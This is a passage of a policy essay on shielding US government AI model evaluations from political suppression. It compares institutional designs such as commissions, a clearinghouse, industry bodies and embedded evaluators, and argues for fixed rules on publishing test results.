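Suppose testers find that a new model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The president favors its developer, has praised the model in public, and wants it on sale next week.

As the center is set up today, an official could tell it not to publish the finding, the developer could say its own tests were fine, and the model could go on sale, all without anyone breaking a law.

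Obernolte's bill would help a little. The director could take the finding to the National Security Council, but its members work for the president who wants the release. Publishing it would risk the director's job. The secretary would have to report to Congress each year on dangerous new abilities, which would give legislators a reason to ask. But they would probably ask after the release, and the secretary would write the answer.

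If a commission voted to publish an evaluation, the president could dismiss the members who voted for it, but the dismissals would be public. If the commission had the power to stop the sale of a model, dismissing enough members might also leave too few to use that power.

Under the clearinghouse proposal, a firm that the developer did not choose would hold the result. The president would have no authority over that firm, so officials who wanted to interfere would have to pressure the clearinghouse to withdraw the firm's accreditation or order a second audit. That would take more people and time, which makes a leak more likely. But a developer with an ally in the White House might not opt in.

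If an industry body found a model dangerous, its developer could dismiss the finding as sabotage, because competitors on the body's board would be glad to hold back a rival's model. If the developer quit the body, only the supervising agency could act, and the president could probably replace that agency's leaders.

Embedded evaluators might discover the danger months earlier, while the developer was still training the model. The president could not fire them. If their contract let them speak, or the law required them to, the public would be most likely to find out under this design. But the power to block the model would belong to an administration that wants it released. A developer might also replace its evaluators with friendlier ones the next year, unless someone else chose them, as in the clearinghouse proposal.

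These designs differ in how many people would have to cooperate to hide a finding and in whether anyone else would notice, but none of them could force a president to act on it.

### Should voters be able to overrule the experts?

Many people would object to insulating an evaluator even if the courts allowed it. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the Court's decision because it lets a president of either party remove people who exercise executive authority. On this view, voters who dislike how the government handles AI can replace the president but not a commissioner with a protected seat. This lack of accountability is more dangerous with AI than with many subjects because laypeople cannot check the experts' work. A small group with similar training and fears could hold back a technology that most voters want.

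This is a serious objection to a body that can block a model because, as Britain's Commons committee argued, deciding how much risk to accept in return for cheaper medicine or faster growth is a political choice.

The objection that insulating an agency from the president weakens voters' control applies much less to a body that only measures. A president who reads that a model helps novices make weapons can still approve the model and explain why. Voters can then judge that decision, but not if officials suppress the finding, so protecting the measurement gives voters more control over the president.

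Measuring and deciding partly overlap, because someone has to choose which dangers to test for and what counts as "serious" help with a weapon. A protected staff that made all those choices alone would be making policy. Elected officials could instead choose the subjects in public instructions, and testers could publish their thresholds before seeing any results, as CAISI did with its choice of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Legislators would still argue about the thresholds, but they would have to do so before knowing which company the thresholds would hurt.

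### Smaller measures

Some changes would need no new institution. Nobody seems to have tested them on an AI evaluator, so the evidence comes from other agencies.

Hiring people with ties to both parties could help an evaluator win support from legislators, as it seems to have done in Britain. In Washington, Ted Cruz's 2024 complaint about federal AI hiring relied largely on the fact that staff had come through a single network of donors. The effect on the public is doubtful, since in an experiment by Binder and colleagues, telling people about the Federal Reserve chair's bipartisan appointment did not raise trust. The Office of Technology Assessment was closed even though its board was balanced between the parties.

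The evidence for using plain technical language is somewhat better. The citrus experiment suggests that leaving presidents out of press releases would avoid some damage, and Kuang and colleagues' survey suggests that an agency can gain trust by explaining itself. But the center's staff do not control what a commerce secretary says about their reports, and neutral words can become political, as "AI safety" did.

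The case for fixed publication rules is the strongest, though it rests on events rather than experiments. Officials could halt the center's reports in June 2026 because publication was optional. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House also declined to publish its framework for vetting new models and showed it only to selected companies. By contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its figures on a schedule, so the bad jobs report of August 2025 came out on time. The commissioner was still fired, which shows that a schedule can protect a report without protecting the head of the agency.

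A rule requiring publication of AI test results would need an exception for details that could help an attacker. Congress could require the center to publish at least a summary within a set time after a model's release, unless officials told the relevant committees in writing why they were withholding it. Legislators could do this by replacing "may" in Obernolte's bill. They would also have to state that a company's right to confidentiality does not cover the test results.
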